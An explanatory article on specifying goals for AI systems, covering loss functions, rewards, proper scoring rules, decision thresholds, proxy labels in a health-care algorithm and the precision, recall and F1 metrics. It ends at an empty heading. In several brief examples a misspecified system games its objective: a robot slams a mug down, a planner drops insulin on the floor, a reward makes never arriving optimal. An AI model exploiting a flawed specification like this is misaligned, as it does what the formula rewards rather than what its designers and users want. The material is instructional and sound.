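# How AI systems are given goals: loss functions, rewards, control costs and temporal-logic specifications

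## What it means to give an algorithm a goal

Engineers give artificial intelligence systems their goals in mathematical form. To make a program recognise people in camera images, an engineer writes a formula that gives wrong answers a higher number than right ones, then runs a procedure that adjusts the program until the number is low. She does not explain to the program what a person is or why it matters. People who build robots, game-playing programs and industrial controllers use other formulas in much the same way. Depending on the field, the formula is called a loss function, reward function, cost function or goal condition. The general term is *specification*, the formal object that defines which behaviour counts as better, or as acceptable.

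Some tasks are easy to specify. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an introduction for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) give the example of choosing which tiles of a CAPTCHA contain a traffic light. For many other tasks, they write, it is hard to express the designer's intent in precise mathematical language.

A robot that carries medicines between hospital wards needs at least four pieces of software, and each takes its goal in a different form.

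- The person detector marks where people are in the camera images. Engineers train it with a loss function, a number for how bad a prediction is, given the recorded right answer.
- The route learner finds out by trial and error which corridors and lifts to use at which hour. This is reinforcement learning, and the specification is a reward, a number that the learner receives after each step.
- The steering controller sets the wheel speeds many times a second. It keeps a cost low (delay, jerky movement, distance from the route) without breaking constraints such as a speed limit.
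- The task planner puts the errands in order. Its specification is a goal state, such as "the insulin is on ward 3", or a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time: "never enter the operating theatre, and eventually reach ward 3".

### Intention, specification, optimiser, behaviour

In everyday talk, "the robot's goal" can mean any of four things. The *intended goal* is what the hospital wants: medicines arrive promptly, nobody gets hurt or startled, and no nurse has to go looking for the robot. The *specification* is what the engineers wrote down. The *optimiser* is the procedure, whether training, planning or solving, that searches for behaviour that scores well on the specification or satisfies it. The *behaviour* is what the robot then does in the corridor.

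Faults can enter at every step. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe one way of dividing the work into two steps, first defining an objective that captures what people want and then optimising for it. Alan Turing drew a similar distinction in 1950 between errors of functioning, in which a faulty machine fails to carry out its instructions, and errors of conclusion, in which the machine works correctly but does not do its task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that errors of conclusion can arise when a program meets a specification that does not properly express what its users require.

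The same article reports the philosopher Raymond Turner's definition of a specification as whatever has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. If a robot does not match its specification, someone corrects the robot. A map of the hospital has no such jurisdiction over the building, since people correct the map when the two differ. Turner calls this an idealisation, because people also revise specifications, for instance when they discover that one does not capture what the client meant. People therefore judge the system against the specification and the specification against the intended goal, but the optimiser receives only the specification.

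Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini named these layers in 2018, and their terms are still used. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical description that matches the designer's wishes completely. The *design specification* is the one the designer actually implements. The *revealed specification* is the one an observer could infer from the system's behaviour. Rudner and Toner illustrate them with a robot that has to move a mug. Ideally, it moves the mug within a certain time without breaking the mug or anything else. The design specification might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. Because that formula has no penalty for breaking the mug, a robot that slams it down in the right place could score very well.

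A gap between the revealed and ideal specifications does not by itself show which step went wrong, and the line between specification and optimiser is not always sharp. Kenton and colleagues include the training algorithm in the specification, and there is a reason to do so, because the choice of algorithm can determine something the designer cares about. Suppose that staff sometimes interrupt a learning robot and take over, and that the designer wants it to learn as if this never happened. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, converges to a policy that ignores the interruptions, while another, SARSA, does not. For most purposes, it is still more useful to call only the formula the specification, because an engineer can then check whether the formula is right before checking whether the search succeeded.

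### Describing behaviour

To compare such different formulas, we need a common description of what they apply to. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, what it carries and which doors are open. An *action* is something the robot can do next. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions that follows. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random (for example, "in the lobby, take the lift four times in five, otherwise the ramp").

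A single policy can produce many trajectories, because lifts break down and people step out of doorways. The *expected value* of a policy is the average score of these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities.

When a policy is judged by its average score, the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order, because they determine which risks are worth taking. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox scores a crash at −50, staying idle at 0 and success at 10. These scores rank the three outcomes correctly. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so it ranks above staying idle, although the human stakeholder in Knox's example would rank it below.

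### Specifications as rankings

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, define an objective specification as something that allows us to rank all the policies available in an environment. In the simplest case it does so through a score G for each trajectory ξ. The score of a policy π is then the expected value

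J(π) = E[G(ξ)],

and π₁ is at least as good as π₂ when J(π₁) ≥ J(π₂).

For a reward, G is the return, the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The sum usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. For a temporal-logic formula, G is 1 if the formula is true of the trajectory and 0 if it is false. The expected value of G is then the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. Policies can therefore be ranked by degree, with one that satisfies the formula 99% of the time above one that satisfies it 95% of the time. When nothing is random, the formula only divides trajectories into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

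Ranking every policy is useful even when the designer only wants the best one. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show why in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using a small grid world that contains a goal square and a fire. If the task is only "reach the goal as quickly as possible", walking straight into the fire and standing still at the start are both non-optimal, and the task doesn't rank one above the other. Subramani and colleagues add that, in practice, training often stops short of the best policy, so the ranking of the policies below it determines what the engineers get.

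Abel and colleagues also separate the designer's question of what the task is from the question of which signal will convey it to the learner. They allow a task to be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories. Reward, in their view, is best seen as a way to convey a task that the designer has already settled on in some other form. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) makes the related point that, in practice, the preferences often belong to a designer who is separate from the agent that maximises the reward.

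The hospital robot's four specifications all fit this scheme. A classifier such as the person detector is a one-step policy, with an image as its state and a prediction as its only action. The specifications differ in what they score and when the system uses them.

| Component | Specification | What it scores | Verdict | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Loss function | One prediction, against the recorded answer | Number, lower is better | In training |
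| Route learner | Reward function | Each step, added up over the trajectory | Number, higher is better | In training |
| Steering controller | Cost function with constraints | A short stretch of predicted trajectory | Number for the cost, yes or no for each constraint | While running, in the common predictive kind of controller |
| Task planner | Goal state or temporal-logic formula | The final state, or the whole trajectory | Yes or no | In planning, before the robot sets off |

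The last column matters in practice. If an engineer changes the controller's cost, the steering changes right away. The detector and the route learner normally run without their loss or reward once training is over, so changing either has no effect until the system is retrained. Even then, what the trained policy pursues in unfamiliar conditions may differ from what the reward measured.

Different fields have different names for similar measures of performance. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) matches return in reinforcement learning with cost in control theory (with the sign reversed), fitness in evolutionary computing and utility in utility theory. The matches are close but not exact. Fitness may be the mean over a handful of trial runs, whereas return involves a true expected value, and control engineers use "cost" both for one step and for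 the whole trajectory. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) sorts some of these terms by role: a preference compares alternatives, a utility function represents preferences in numbers, and a reward function provides a signal to learn from. Knox and colleagues observe that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises, whatever that measure is called.

### What a reward of 7 means

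Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that an agent's reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They borrow a distinction from linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. For example, "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but describe the same event. On their account, rewards belong to the form of a goal. The goal's meaning is a preference over ways of behaving, and getting from the form to the meaning requires a further rule.

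The rule for combining rewards can change which sequence of rewards is preferred. Under a plain sum, the sequence 2, −1, 0, 4 beats 3, 0, 0, 0 by 5 to 3. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first sequence is worth 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2 and the second is still worth 3, so the preference reverses.

Different numbers can also represent the same preferences. Abel and Ho cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical result that if someone's preferences between gambles obey certain axioms, a utility function can represent them, and multiplying every utility by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the preferences. With step-by-step rewards, however, adding a constant can change the best policy. If the robot gets −1 per step until it arrives, the best policy is the fastest one. If 2 is added to each of those rewards, the robot earns 1 for every step on the way, so the best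 policy is never to arrive. According to Knox's slides, adding the same amount to every reward is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have equal length, which is not the case for tasks that end at a goal.

The form of a specification still matters to the engineer, because two specifications with the same meaning can differ greatly in how easy they are to optimise. Rewards that depend only on the latest step are appealing largely because they suit efficient planning and learning methods, although they cannot express every task.

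Abel and Ho suspect that any account of goals that relates to experience will reduce to some kind of preference. That preference may not always be complete. Subramani and colleagues require a specification to rank any two policies, whereas the orderings in Abel and colleagues may leave some pairs unranked, and some philosophers, including Ruth Chang, deny that every pair of experiences can be compared. The hospital may have no settled view on how many minutes of delay are worth one startled visitor, but a formula that adds both into a single number still contains a specific trade-off between them.

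### Misspecified, underspecified, overspecified

If a specification is a ranking, it can fail to match the intended goal in more than one way. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) gives exact definitions for a world without chance, where the actions, their effects, the starting state and the designer's target trajectory are all fixed. A specification is *misspecified* if no optimal solution produces the target. It is *underspecified* if the target is optimal but some other trajectory is too. It is *overspecified* if it singles out the target but a smaller specification would too.

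The task planner can supply an example of each. Suppose it looks for the shortest plan.

- **Misspecified:** the engineer writes "the tray is empty" where she means that the insulin is on ward 3. The shortest plan is to put the insulin down on the pharmacy floor.
- **Underspecified:** she writes "the insulin is on ward 3", and two routes are equally short. One of them passes the room where premature babies sleep. She would certainly choose the other, and the planner may return either.
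- **Overspecified:** she adds that the robot must take lift B, which lies on the only shortest route anyway.

The extra clause about the lift causes no problem until lift B breaks down. Then the robot has no acceptable plan, even with a ramp next to the lift. *Object-oriented requirements* (2019) quotes an older definition by Bertrand Meyer that fits this case. A text is overspecified if it contains an element that corresponds to a feature of a possible solution and not to a feature of the problem. Meyer uses "silence" for the opposite fault, in which the text never covers a feature of the problem.

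Under Rani and colleagues' definitions, correct specification is a weak guarantee. A reward of zero everywhere gives every policy the same return, so the optimal trajectories include whatever the designer wants. This reward therefore counts as correctly specified for any target, even though it is as underspecified as a reward can be.

The definitions are also strict in the other direction, since they count any second optimal trajectory as a defect, even though designers often do not mind having one. *Semantic Guidance and Feedback for the Construction of Specifications and Implementations* (2013), which deals with ordinary programs, divides behaviours into good, bad and don't-care. An accurate specification accepts all the good behaviours and none of the bad, and may accept or reject the rest. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, a paper on natural and formal languages, make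 a similar distinction for everyday instructions. Sometimes a speaker leaves a detail open because any choice will do. Sometimes she has a preference and relies on the listener to infer it, as when a manager says "handle the deployment". Sometimes she discovers her preference only when she sees the result. Leaving the detail open is safe only in the first case. It seems best to call a specification underspecified when it leaves open a choice that the designer would want to make.

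What a designer leaves out also affects how easy the failure is to notice. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. When the gap concerned the goal, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for what they needed. When it concerned a constraint, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. Someone checking only task completion would have missed most of these violations.

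## Loss functions: the goal a classifier is trained on

Before training, the hospital robot's person detector is a program with millions of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and it recognises nobody. To train it, engineers collect images from the robot's camera, and people record for each image whether it shows a person. The recorded answer is the *label*. For an image x with label y, the detector f outputs a prediction f(x), and the loss is ℓ(f(x), y). Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over all n examples small:

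L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The training program usually searches in small steps. For each batch of images, it calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, then shifts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers keep some labelled images out of training and measure the loss on them afterwards to check that the detector has not just memorised its examples.

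The designers want a low loss on the images the robot will meet in the corridors, but they cannot average over images that do not exist yet. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) splits the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three parts. The model may be too limited to represent the best rule (approximation error), the examples are only a sample (estimation error), and the search stops before it reaches the minimum (optimisation error). None of the parts can be negative, so the model minimises its real objective only if all three are zero, which practically never happens. The argument is sound, but it does not quantify these errors, and for many classifiers the gap is small enough to tolerate. The failures later in this section are more troublesome because the system does the wrong thing even when the average loss is low.

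### 0-1 loss and log loss

The simplest loss for a classifier is *0-1 loss*, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the share of wrong answers.

Most classifiers, though, output a probability. If the detector gives probability p that an image shows a person, *log loss* (or cross-entropy) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded answer. That is −ln p if the label is "person" and −ln(1 − p) if the label is "no person". Here are both losses for five predictions, counting a probability of 0.5 or more as "person" for the 0-1 loss:

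| Probability of a person | Label | 0-1 loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Person | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | Person | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | Person | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | Person | 1 | 4.61 |
| 0.40 | No person | 0 | 0.51 |
| **Average** | | **0.40** | **1.31** |

The two wrong answers have the same 0-1 loss, but the confident one has about five times the log loss of the hesitant one and accounts for 70% of the total log loss. A detector that gave probability 0 to a person being present when one was there would have infinite log loss.

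Log loss has another property that matters more. Suppose that 30% of the images with a certain kind of blurred shape behind a glass door show a person. If the detector outputs p for all of them, its average log loss is

0.3 × (−ln p) + 0.7 × (−ln(1 − p)).

The average loss is 0.76 for p = 0.1, 0.61 for p = 0.3 and 0.69 for p = 0.5, so it is lowest at the true frequency. This holds in general. If the true probability is q, the slope of the average loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is negative when p is below q, zero at p = q and positive when p is above q. The average loss is therefore lowest only at p = q, and statisticians call a loss with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*.

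Some reasonable-looking losses are not proper. One is the absolute difference between p and the label, where the label is 1 for a person and 0 for nobody. For the blurred shapes, answering with the true probability of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while answering 0 gives 0.30. Training on this loss would therefore push the detector to answer 0 for these shapes. With 0-1 loss, every answer below 0.5 has the same average loss of 0.30, so the loss does not distinguish an answer of 1% from an answer of 49%.

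Log loss is also standard outside image classification. Developers use it to pretrain large language models, where the "label" is the next piece of text.

### Why a smooth loss stands in for 0-1 loss

The share of wrong answers is hard to train on, even if it is all an engineer cares about. Suppose the detector gives 0.40 for an image that does show a person, and a slight change in the parameters would raise this to 0.41. The 0-1 loss is 1 before and after the change, so it gives the search no direction. Log loss does give one, because it falls from 0.92 to 0.89.

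Engineers therefore minimise one loss in the hope of lowering another. In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out when this is justified. Suppose a classifier outputs a score that is positive for "person" and negative for "no person". The *margin* m is this score with its sign reversed when the label is "no person", so a positive margin means a right answer. Several methods popular at the time, including support vector machines, AdaBoost and logistic regression, replace the step of the 0-1 loss at m = 0 with a convex curve, which has no false low points where a search could get stuck. Logistic regression uses log loss, which in terms of the margin is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

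The mathematicians proved an inequality that limits how far the error rate can be from its minimum, given how far the substitute loss is from its own. For a convex curve, the inequality is useful exactly when the curve has a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0. Log loss meets this condition, with a slope of −½, so the error rate approaches its minimum as the average log loss approaches its own.

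"Lowest possible" here means lowest among all conceivable rules. If the model cannot represent the best rule, the parameters that minimise log loss may differ from those that minimise errors. Bartlett and colleagues wrote in 2006 that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks, but the reverse has since happened. The log loss of a deep network is convex in the network's final score but not in its parameters. The paper's result still helps an engineer choose a loss, but convexity no longer guarantees that the search will find the minimum.

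### From a probability to a decision

A probability does not yet tell the robot whether to stop. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let c_FP be the cost of a false positive, a stop when nobody is there, and c_FN the cost of a false negative, driving on when somebody is. If the probability of a person is p, driving on has an expected cost of p × c_FN, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP. Stopping is cheaper when

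p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. At a probability of 2%, driving on has an expected loss of 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, while stopping has an expected loss of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the robot should stop even though there is very probably nobody there. A robot whose detector used the usual 50% threshold would drive on.

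About 99 in 100 of the stops that the robot makes just above the low threshold are needless. How many false alarms the staff will tolerate is partly a matter of precision and recall, which have their own section. The low threshold also makes the decision depend on whether the true probability is 0.5% or 2%, and engineers need a great many test images to tell those apart.

An alternative is to put the costs into the loss itself. Ho and Wookey (2020), in *The Real-World-Weight Cross-Entropy Loss Function*, proposed a log loss in which real-world costs, such as financial ones, serve as weights. In the robot's case, an engineer would multiply the loss by 99 whenever the label is "person". The output that minimises the weighted loss is no longer the true probability q but

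99q / (99q + 1 − q).

For q = 1% this is exactly 0.5, so a weighted detector with a 50% threshold ideally makes the same decisions as an unweighted one with a 1% threshold. An engineer who used both the weighting and the 1% threshold would account twice for how much worse it is to miss a person than to stop needlessly, and the robot would stop for anything with more than about a 1-in-10,000 chance of being a person.

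Loss weights can help when the model is too small to get everything right, because they direct its limited capacity towards avoiding the more serious mistakes. Otherwise, it seems better to account for how serious each kind of mistake is when setting the threshold. If the hospital decides that the robot stops too often, it can change the threshold in a minute, whereas changing the weights requires retraining the detector. Using the threshold also keeps the detector's output a probability that other software can use.

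### Errors with unequal costs: Google Photos

In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) distinguishes between reporting probabilities and acting on them. A classifier that only passes probabilities to the rest of a system should be as accurate and well calibrated as possible. (It is *calibrated* if about 70% of the things to which it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true.) But a system that posts a label on somebody's photograph is taking an action, and some wrong labels do far more harm than others.

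His example is Google Photos, an app that sorts users' pictures into folders by what they show. In 2015 the software engineer Jacky Alciné found that the app had made him a folder called "gorillas". According to The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021), the folder held more than 80 photos he had taken of a Black friend at a concert.

Russell grants that nobody outside Google knows exactly how the error came about, but he is almost certain that Google's algorithm minimised a fixed loss that weighted every error equally, so that confusing a person with a gorilla counted no more than confusing two breeds of terrier. This is a conjecture based on the outcome, and there are other explanations. In a 2023 New York Times article included in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, former Google employees blamed a shortage of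 photos of Black people in the training data. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020), Yonatan Zunger of Google mentioned poor lighting and low resolution, and said the software had earlier tagged people of all races as dogs.

These explanations can all be true. Poor data would explain why the classifier was wrong about the friend, and equal costs would explain why the app showed the label despite any doubt. Which mattered more depends on the probability the classifier assigned to "gorilla". If it was 60%, a threshold based on realistic costs would have kept the label off the screen, but at 99.9% it might not have, and Google would have needed a better classifier.

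Specifying the right costs is hard because a classifier with 2,000 labels can mistake one category for another in almost 4 million ways, each with its own cost. Russell suggests that the algorithm should treat the costs as uncertain, ask the designers about some of them (is it worse to mistake a dog for a cat, or a person for an animal?) and leave an image unlabelled when the uncertainty is too great. This would probably help with errors as glaring as this one. It would help less with labels that the designers don't recognise as insulting, since a label is often offensive because of history that the images don't show.

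Google chose a blunter solution. In a 2018 WIRED report, also in the AI Incident Database, the company confirmed that it had blocked "gorilla" as a label and search term after the incident, along with "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". This amounts to assigning an infinite loss to a false positive, which raises the threshold so far that no probability can justify the label. It also left users unable to search for some animals. When The New York Times tested the app on 44 images in 2023, it found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's photo app had a similar gap.

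### Labels that stand in for something else

A loss measures how far a prediction is from its label. If the label records something other than what the designer cares about, further training only makes the system better at predicting that instead.

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because places are expensive, they use commercial software to predict who needs one. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' medical records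 and insurance claims. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the difference was gone. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

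The algorithm did not use race as an input. The problem was its label, each patient's medical spending in the following year, which the developers used as a proxy for health needs. At the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients. The algorithm did well at predicting spending. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so a developer who tested it on held-out spending data, even separately for each group, would have found little sign of a problem.

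To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors on two thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The percentages are for the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
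|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three predictors predicts the others' labels passably well, and a developer could defend any of them, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Doctors corrected little of the bias when they decided whom to enrol. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

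The remedy was to change only the label. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

The new label is still a proxy. A chronic condition gets into the records only if somebody diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are, and a count of conditions may keep part of the old distortion. (The main finding does not rest on diagnoses alone, because at equal scores Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function.) The programme ought to take the patients who would *benefit* most, but neither label measures that benefit. Who would benefit is a question about cause and effect, and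 health systems instead assume that the sickest benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues are optimistic that developers can fix such labels, but add that this takes people who know the field well, and that there is no single precise measure of health.

### Equal test loss, different behaviour

Suppose the costs and the labels are right. The engineers train the person detector twice on the same images, changing only the random numbers with which training starts, and both versions miss one person in a thousand on the test images. The choice between them still matters, because one version relies on heads and shoulders and the other on legs. The test didn't reveal this difference because nearly everyone in the images was standing, but the second version fails on patients who sit in wheelchairs with blankets over their knees.

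D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that real systems have this problem. They call a training pipeline (the model, the data and the procedure) underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. Because the predictors have the same average loss, arbitrary details of the procedure determine which one the engineers get.

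Underspecification differs from a better-known failure, in which the data favour the wrong rule. One classifier of skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the predictor with the lowest loss had to use them, and engineers would expect the same defect from every training run. In an underspecified pipeline, a predictor that behaves well may be among those with the lowest loss, but training may still produce one that behaves badly.

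To tell the two apart, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same pipeline with different random seeds and ran *stress tests* on the resulting models. Some of these tests compare accuracy between groups, some use images or text that differ from the training data in a known way, and some alter one feature of an input to see whether the answer changes when it should not. Models with practically equal scores on the ordinary test differed on the stress tests, whereas they should all have got worse together if the data favoured the wrong rule. The researchers found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, using pipelines like those companies put into production.

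They recommend that developers state what behaviour an application requires, test for it separately, and look for ways to build the requirement into training. Their results suggest that this need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test. However, somebody has to think of the requirement first. A test with wheelchairs would expose the bad detector, but if nobody thinks of wheelchairs, the hospital will discover the problem only when the detector is in use.

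More data would narrow the choice, though perhaps never enough to settle it. Maier and colleagues argue that any finite sample fits far more predictors than the few that are best, so some inputs will keep producing the wrong generalisation even as models and datasets grow. They do not measure how fast such inputs become rarer, which a hospital would want to know. They also point out that a system can change the data it receives. Once the robot is in service, nurses may learn to squeeze past it in places where nobody walked when the engineers collected their images.

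The natural response is to retrain on new images from the corridors, but retraining selects a predictor afresh from the set with low loss. The new detector may fail where the old one did not, so the engineers have to repeat the stress tests each time they retrain.

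## Accuracy, precision and recall: the goals a classifier is judged by

Each time engineers retrain the person detector, they must decide whether the new version is better than the old one. They could compare their log loss, but the hospital wants to know how often the robot will miss somebody and how often it will stop for nothing. So the engineers choose a threshold, turn each probability into a yes or a no, and count the right and wrong answers. A *metric* is a formula that turns these counts into a single number.

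### Four counts and four metrics

Suppose the engineers test the detector on 10,000 camera frames, 100 of which show a person. The detector reports a person in 90 of those 100 frames, and it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the 9,900 empty ones. A *confusion matrix* sorts the frames by what they show and what the detector reported:

| | Person in the frame | Nobody in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector reports a person** | 90 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) |
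| **Detector reports nobody** | 10 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics answer different questions about this table.

- *Accuracy*: what share of all frames does the detector get right? (TP + TN) / all frames = 9,495/10,000 = 94.95%.
- *Recall*: what share of the frames with a person does it find? TP / (TP + FN) = 90/100 = 90%.
- *Precision*: when it reports a person, how often is somebody there? TP / (TP + FP) = 90/585 = 15.4%.
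- *F1*: how good are precision and recall together? F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 180/685 = 26.3%.

The detector is right about 95% of the time, yet about 85% of its alarms are false.

The table compares this sensitive detector with three others on the same frames to show how much the choice of metric matters. A reserved detector finds 60 of the 100 people and raises 99 false alarms. The other two ignore the camera; one never reports a person and the other always does. The last column gives the total cost if missing a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the ratio used earlier to set the threshold.

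| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost, in needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 94.95% | 15.4% | 90% | 26.3% | 1,485 |
| Reserved | 98.61% | 37.7% | 60% | 46.3% | 4,059 |
| Never reports | 99% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 9,900 |
| Always reports | 1% | 1% | 100% | 2.0% | 9,900 |

Each of the four detectors is the best by some metric. The one that never finds anyone has the highest accuracy, the one that stops the robot at every frame has the highest recall, and the reserved one has the highest precision and F1. The sensitive detector ranks first only in the cost column.

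### How common people are

The ranking also depends on where the robot drives. Suppose the sensitive detector keeps its 90% recall and 5% false-alarm rate everywhere, and only the share b of frames with a person changes. Its precision is then 0.9b / (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b)).

| Frames with a person | Accuracy | Accuracy of never reporting | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50% | 94.7% | 92.3% |
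| 10% | 94.5% | 90% | 66.7% | 76.6% |
| 1% | 94.95% | 99% | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 1.8% | 3.5% |

The detector would have a precision of 95% on a balanced test set, where half the images contain people, but only 15% in a quiet corridor, where people rarely appear. It is more accurate than a program that never reports anybody only where people appear in more than about 5% of frames.

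Programs that check language models' output have the same problem, because they also look for something fairly rare. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) cites the HALLMARK benchmark, on which false positives can dominate the results of a checker in use, even one with high recall.

### Why F1 has a moving threshold

F1 is popular for rare classes because it leaves out the true negatives. If the engineers added a million frames of blank wall and the detector got them all right, its accuracy would rise to 99.95%, while its F1 would stay at 26.3%.

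Unlike log loss, F1 is not an average of losses for the individual frames. For example, a detector might run on two batches of two frames, where one frame in each batch shows a person. In the first batch it gets both frames right, so F1 is 1. In the second it reports nobody, so F1 is 0. If F1 were an average over frames, it would be 0.5 for all four together, but with one person found, no false alarms and one person missed, it is 2/(2 + 0 + 1) = 0.67. For this reason, engineers often train on log loss and choose the threshold that maximises F1 afterwards.

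Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator is the number of frames in which the detector reports a person plus the number in which there is one. If the engineers lower the threshold just enough to report one more frame, which shows a person with probability s, the numerator rises by 2s on average and the denominator rises by 1. This improves F1 only if 2s is larger than the current F1, which means s > F1/2. The engineers should therefore keep adding frames, the most probable first, until s has fallen to half of the F1 they have reached.

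Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is never above 50%. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) covers versions of F1 that weight recall more or less heavily. For the F2 score, which favours recall, the threshold is never above 20%.

The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on how good the detector is, whereas a threshold set by fixed penalties depends only on how bad the two mistakes are. If the best achievable F1 is 0.9, the threshold is 45%, as if missing a person were 1.2 times as bad as a needless stop. If a scratched lens lowers the best F1 to 0.2, the threshold falls to 10%, as if missing a person were nine times as bad, although the harm to a person in the corridor hasn't changed.

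Whether the F1-maximising rule labels an item positive also depends on the other items in the batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the rule labels an item with a 10% probability positive if it is the most probable one in its batch. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the same item is labelled negative.

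The strangest case is a detector whose output carries no information. Suppose the lens is so dirty that every frame gets the same probability of containing a person, the base rate b of 1%. Reporting a person in every frame gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), or 1.98%. Half of that is 0.99%, just below each frame's probability, so the rule is to report a person in every frame. Lipton and colleagues proved that this holds for any base rate above zero. Maximising accuracy with the same detector would mean reporting nobody.

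They met this problem when they assigned subject headings to biomedical articles from a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. They set a threshold for each term so as to maximise *macro F1*, the average of the terms' separate F1 scores. For some rare terms the model had almost no information, and the threshold for "Platypus" was 0.023%. The system then assigned "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles, and "Phosphinic Acids" almost as often as "Female". Nobody would use a single classifier with such a low F1, but a low score is easy to overlook in an average over thousands of terms. When the researchers pooled all the terms into one F1 score instead, they saw no such oddities.

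### The costs behind each metric

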